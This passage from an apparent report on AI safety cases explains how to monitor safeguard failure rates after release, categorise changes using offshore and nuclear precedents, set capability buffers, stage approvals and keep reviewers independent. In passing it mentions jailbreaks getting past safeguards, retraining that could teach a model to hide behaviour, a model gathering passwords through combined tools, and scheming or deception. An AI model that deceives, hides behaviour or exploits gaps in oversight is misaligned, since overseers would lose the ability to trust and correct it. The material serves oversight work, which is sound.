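The claim comes from the "rule of three". If the safeguard fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

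(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/30,000 = 1 in 10,000

The number 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After release, the developer identifies 20,000 harmful requests from real users. If the claim were true, it should expect at most two to succeed, but six do. With an average of two, the chance of six or more is

P(6 or more) = 1 − e^−2 × (1 + 2 + 2^2/2! + 2^3/3! + 2^4/4! + 2^5/5!)

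≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

The 1.7% figure means that a safeguard exactly at the claimed limit would do this badly about once in 60 such samples. It is not the probability that the claim is true. The observed rate is 3 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.5 in 10,000, so the whole interval is above the claimed limit.

#### Which claim falls

| Part of the case | Status after the six failures |
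|---|---|
| Evidence: the safeguard stopped all 30,000 test requests | Still true |
| Inference: the test requests resemble real ones | In serious doubt |
| Claim: the safeguard fails at most once in 10,000 harmful requests | Withdrawn |
| Objective: the overall risk is acceptable | Unsupported until the developer repairs the argument |

Bad luck in the original tests is an unlikely explanation. If the safeguard would fail on an average of 3 in 10,000 requests like those in the tests, the chance of 30,000 clean results would have been about e^−9, or 1 in 8,000. More probably, real users do something that the testers didn't, or attackers have since learned a new method. The developer should look first at how the six requests differed from the tests, because running the old tests again would probably find no failures.

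#### Who is told, and what happens meanwhile

The person monitoring the indicator alerts the manager responsible for the safety case. That manager tells the reviewer which claim has failed and tells the decision-maker that part of the basis for the approval no longer holds. If the failures meet a legal definition of a serious incident, the developer also reports them to the authorities.

The developer can act before a new case is ready. It could block the method behind the six successes, limit the most dangerous subjects to verified users and postpone any plan to offer the model more widely. How far it goes should depend on the harm a single success could cause. A tripled failure rate may justify only a repair if the safeguard stops people from getting insults written, but if it stops them from getting help with a biological weapon, the developer should switch off the affected ability until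 the reviewer has examined the repair.

To restore the original claim, the developer needs 30,000 new tests without a failure, including tests of the kinds of request that got through. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same limit. The developer could instead claim a higher failure rate and add another safeguard, but the decision-maker would then be approving a different argument.

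#### Two ways to misread the numbers

The calculation assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently. If all six successes came from one jailbreak posted online, they are closer to one discovery than six. That isn't reassuring, because thousands of people may read the post.

Frequent checking also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer's system receives 20,000 harmful requests every week, and the developer raises the alarm whenever six or more succeed in a week. If the true rate stayed at the claimed limit, there would be about a 58% chance of at least one alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to eight would cut that to about 6%. But if the true rate had tripled, the higher threshold would also reduce the chance of noticing in any given week from 55% to 26%. The developer should choose the threshold before release, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad week.

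### Dynamic safety cases

A large safety case may contain hundreds of claims, so staff can easily miss which ones depend on a test result that has just changed. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which producers would keep connected to data from the running system. Other researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI, combining performance indicators with arguments that software can partly check.

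The producer stores the case as linked records instead of as a document. Each claim links to its evidence, its assumptions, the model version it covers and any indicator that could refute it. In the invented example, software would compare six failures with the threshold, mark the 1-in-10,000 claim as failed, trace the links up to the overall objective and alert the people responsible. It could do the same when an engineer replaces the model, by marking every test result from the old version.

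Software can follow only the links that someone has recorded. If the producer never considered that users might split a harmful request across several accounts, no indicator will measure it, and seeing every indicator read normal could make staff less likely to look for problems. Software also can't determine whether a new jailbreak is a minor variation on a known one or a reason to abandon the argument.

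A sensible division of work would let software withdraw a claim automatically but require a person to restore it. At worst, a mistaken withdrawal usually wastes some time. If software could also rewrite the argument until every claim passed again, perhaps nobody would understand the case, even though it would always look up to date.

Buhl and colleagues say more research is needed on when and how to update an AI system's safety case after release, and suggest looking at software and self-driving cars.

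### Which changes need approval

Developers change their systems constantly, and a reviewer who had to approve every change would soon approve them without reading them. The parties therefore need to agree in advance which changes require the reviewer's approval.

In the offshore industry, an operator has to reopen its safety case when a change is "material". HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. Its examples include new equipment, but also a new owner, a major change of contractor and use beyond the original design life. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that handed its monitoring to another company would need to reopen its case, even if the model stayed the same.

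Under the offshore regulations, moving a production installation to a new location is always a material change, but work on a well never is. A material revision takes effect only after the operator has sent it to the authority, normally at least three months ahead, and the authority has accepted it. *Health & Safety*, by the trade body OEUK, notes that the official guidance calls safety cases "living" documents.

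Nuclear sites sort changes into finer categories. ONR's *LC22*, another guide for inspectors, describes four, and an AI developer could adapt them:

| Nuclear category | Possible AI equivalent | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: could greatly increase radiological risk or alter the main safety argument; usually needs ONR's approval | Removing a safeguard that the argument relies on, or publishing the weights | Reviewer examines it and decision-maker approves it beforehand |
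| 2: could cause a significant but smaller hazard, while the main argument stands; the operator informs ONR | Adding a tool for users the case already covers | Reviewer agrees beforehand and informs the decision-maker |
| 3: minor effect on safety; ONR doesn't normally consider it | Adjusting the model's tone, with no change in its safety tests | Producer, with the reviewer checking a sample |
| 4: could not affect nuclear safety | Changing the colours of the chat window | Producer |

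ONR expects operators to choose the category by asking what could happen if the change went wrong and no safety system intervened. Without this rule, almost any change would look minor. Suppose a developer wants to let a model send emails, with a filter to block dangerous ones. If the developer assumes the filter works, the new ability seems harmless and could go in category 3, where nobody outside the team has to check whether the filter works. Operators can sometimes count on a proven safety system when choosing the category, but only if the change clearly doesn't affect that system.

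The producer normally categorises a change first and has a reason to choose a low category. HSE lets offshore operators decide whether a change is material but keeps the power to challenge their decisions. To do the same, a reviewer of an AI safety case would need access to the full list of changes, including those the developer considered trivial.

When a repair is urgent, for example when attackers are using a jailbreak, the developer should be able to make it at once and have the reviewer check it afterwards. This exception should cover restrictions outside the model, such as filters or switching off a tool. A quick round of extra training is riskier because it could teach the model to hide the behaviour.

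### How small changes escape review

A developer can follow these rules and still end up with a system that nobody has approved. Suppose it must return to the reviewer whenever a change raises the safeguard's failure rate by more than 15%. Eight successive changes that each raise the rate by 10% would need no review, but together they would more than double it (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

The simplest remedy is to compare each new version with the last one the reviewer approved, rather than with the immediately preceding version. The second change would then bring the total increase to 21% and trigger a review.

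Some effects don't show up in a single rate. One team might give a model long-term memory while another gives it access to staff email. Each addition could be acceptable alone, but together they might let the model collect passwords over several months. The fatal hazard on the Nimrod also came from several modifications made over 20 years.

ONR's inspectors therefore check the combined effect of changes and watch for operators who split a serious change into smaller ones with lower categories. When a change does need several stages, the operator may have to put them under one "master" proposal. Operators also keep a register of current and planned changes so that two teams don't make conflicting changes to the same equipment.

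Temporary changes can become permanent when people forget to reverse them. Nuclear operators are expected to label temporary modifications, give them a time limit and confirm that the plant has returned to its approved state. An AI developer could do the same when an engineer turns off a monitor to investigate a fault. Ideally, the monitor would switch back on automatically.

### When AI improves faster than reviewers work

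Suppose the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every four months. During a review of *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4):

- one month: about 1.2-fold
- three months: about 1.7-fold
- six months: about 2.8-fold
- five years, the offshore interval: about 33,000-fold

Nobody should take the last figure as a forecast, but it shows why AI developers can't simply copy the offshore schedule.

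A three-month review can still describe a model accurately if the model's weights and tools stay the same. But by the time the report arrives, the developer may have a stronger successor, outsiders may have built better software around the original model, and attackers may be using newer models to break its safeguards. The April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case took about three months of part-time work, while DeepMind expected the case to cover successors for four months.

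#### Capability buffers

A capability buffer is the gap between what a model can do now and the level at which the safety argument would fail. With steady growth, the time it buys is

time = doubling time × log2(danger level / current level)

Suppose the argument fails for a model that can handle 40-hour tasks, the current model can handle ten-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months. The buffer then lasts 4 × log2(40/10) = 8 months. If a review takes three months and installing stronger safeguards takes two more, the developer must start at least five months before models reach the 40-hour level. The update trigger is therefore a model that can handle tasks of about 17 hours (40 / 2^(5/4)).

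DeepMind has used alert thresholds for a similar purpose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

Buffers depend on accurate measurement and steady progress. If the model in the example could really handle 20-hour tasks, half the buffer would be gone and the developer would already be late. A new training method could also bring several months of expected progress at once. Task length is only a stand-in, because a model could become much better at deception without handling longer tasks. A developer should therefore use a separate buffer for each ability that its argument depends on, and make it larger where the tests are poor.

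#### Staged approval

A decision-maker can also approve one step at a time, as ONR does with hold points on nuclear sites and OpenAI does with its separate safety reviews. A developer might get permission to offer a model to 1,000 vetted users for a month, then to all paying customers, then to everyone. Each stage limits the harm from a mistake and produces evidence for the next decision.

Staged approval also lets the reviewer examine the monitoring system, the emergency shutdown and the structure of the argument while the model is still being trained. That leaves only the model's test results and any late changes for the end. This saves time when delay matters most, as long as the reviewer still checks how the parts work together.

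Early stages can miss rare failures. If a small trial produces 2,000 harmful requests and the safeguard fails on 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 55%. The decision-maker therefore shouldn't treat a month without failures as strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Refusing approval may also become harder at each stage, because by the later stages customers rely on the model and the company has advertised it.

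A time limit on an approval makes it easier for the regulator to refuse. ONR's permission for Hunterston expired after about six months of operation, so EDF had to justify running the reactor any longer. Without the limit, ONR would have had to find grounds to shut it down. An AI approval that expired after four months unless the decision-maker renewed it would likewise keep the burden of proof on the developer. It would protect the public less if renewal became automatic.

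### Reviewers who never leave

Reviewing every important change requires almost continual contact between reviewer and producer, which can slowly erode the reviewer's independence. The reviewer gets to know the engineers, hears about their deadlines and sees how hard they work. By the fifth version, a claim may be so familiar that the reviewer forgets they never tested it. They have also suggested improvements to earlier versions, so they are partly judging their own advice, as regulators do after years of discussions with an applicant.

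Embedded assessors have an especially strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer if they hope to return. ITPro reports that OpenAI, for example, plans further embedded engagements in the longer term.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer has grown used to a case's problems. If a reviewer raises 20 objections to the first version and two to the sixth, the developer may have fixed the problems, or the reviewer may have stopped noticing them. The decision-maker can check by giving the sixth version to someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones. If the new reviewer finds ten serious problems, the regular reviewer has probably stopped noticing them.

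Offshore operators face this problem when they review their own cases. HSE suggests that the five-yearly review include people who neither operate the installation nor maintain its safety case. Financial auditors rotate instead. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years, although the same firm can continue.

When reviewers rotate, a new reviewer may spend weeks learning what the old one knew and can miss faults in the meantime. A developer could keep one reviewer for routine changes and bring in a different team for each full review. The regular reviewer would explain the system's history only after the new team had read the case alone and written down its first doubts.
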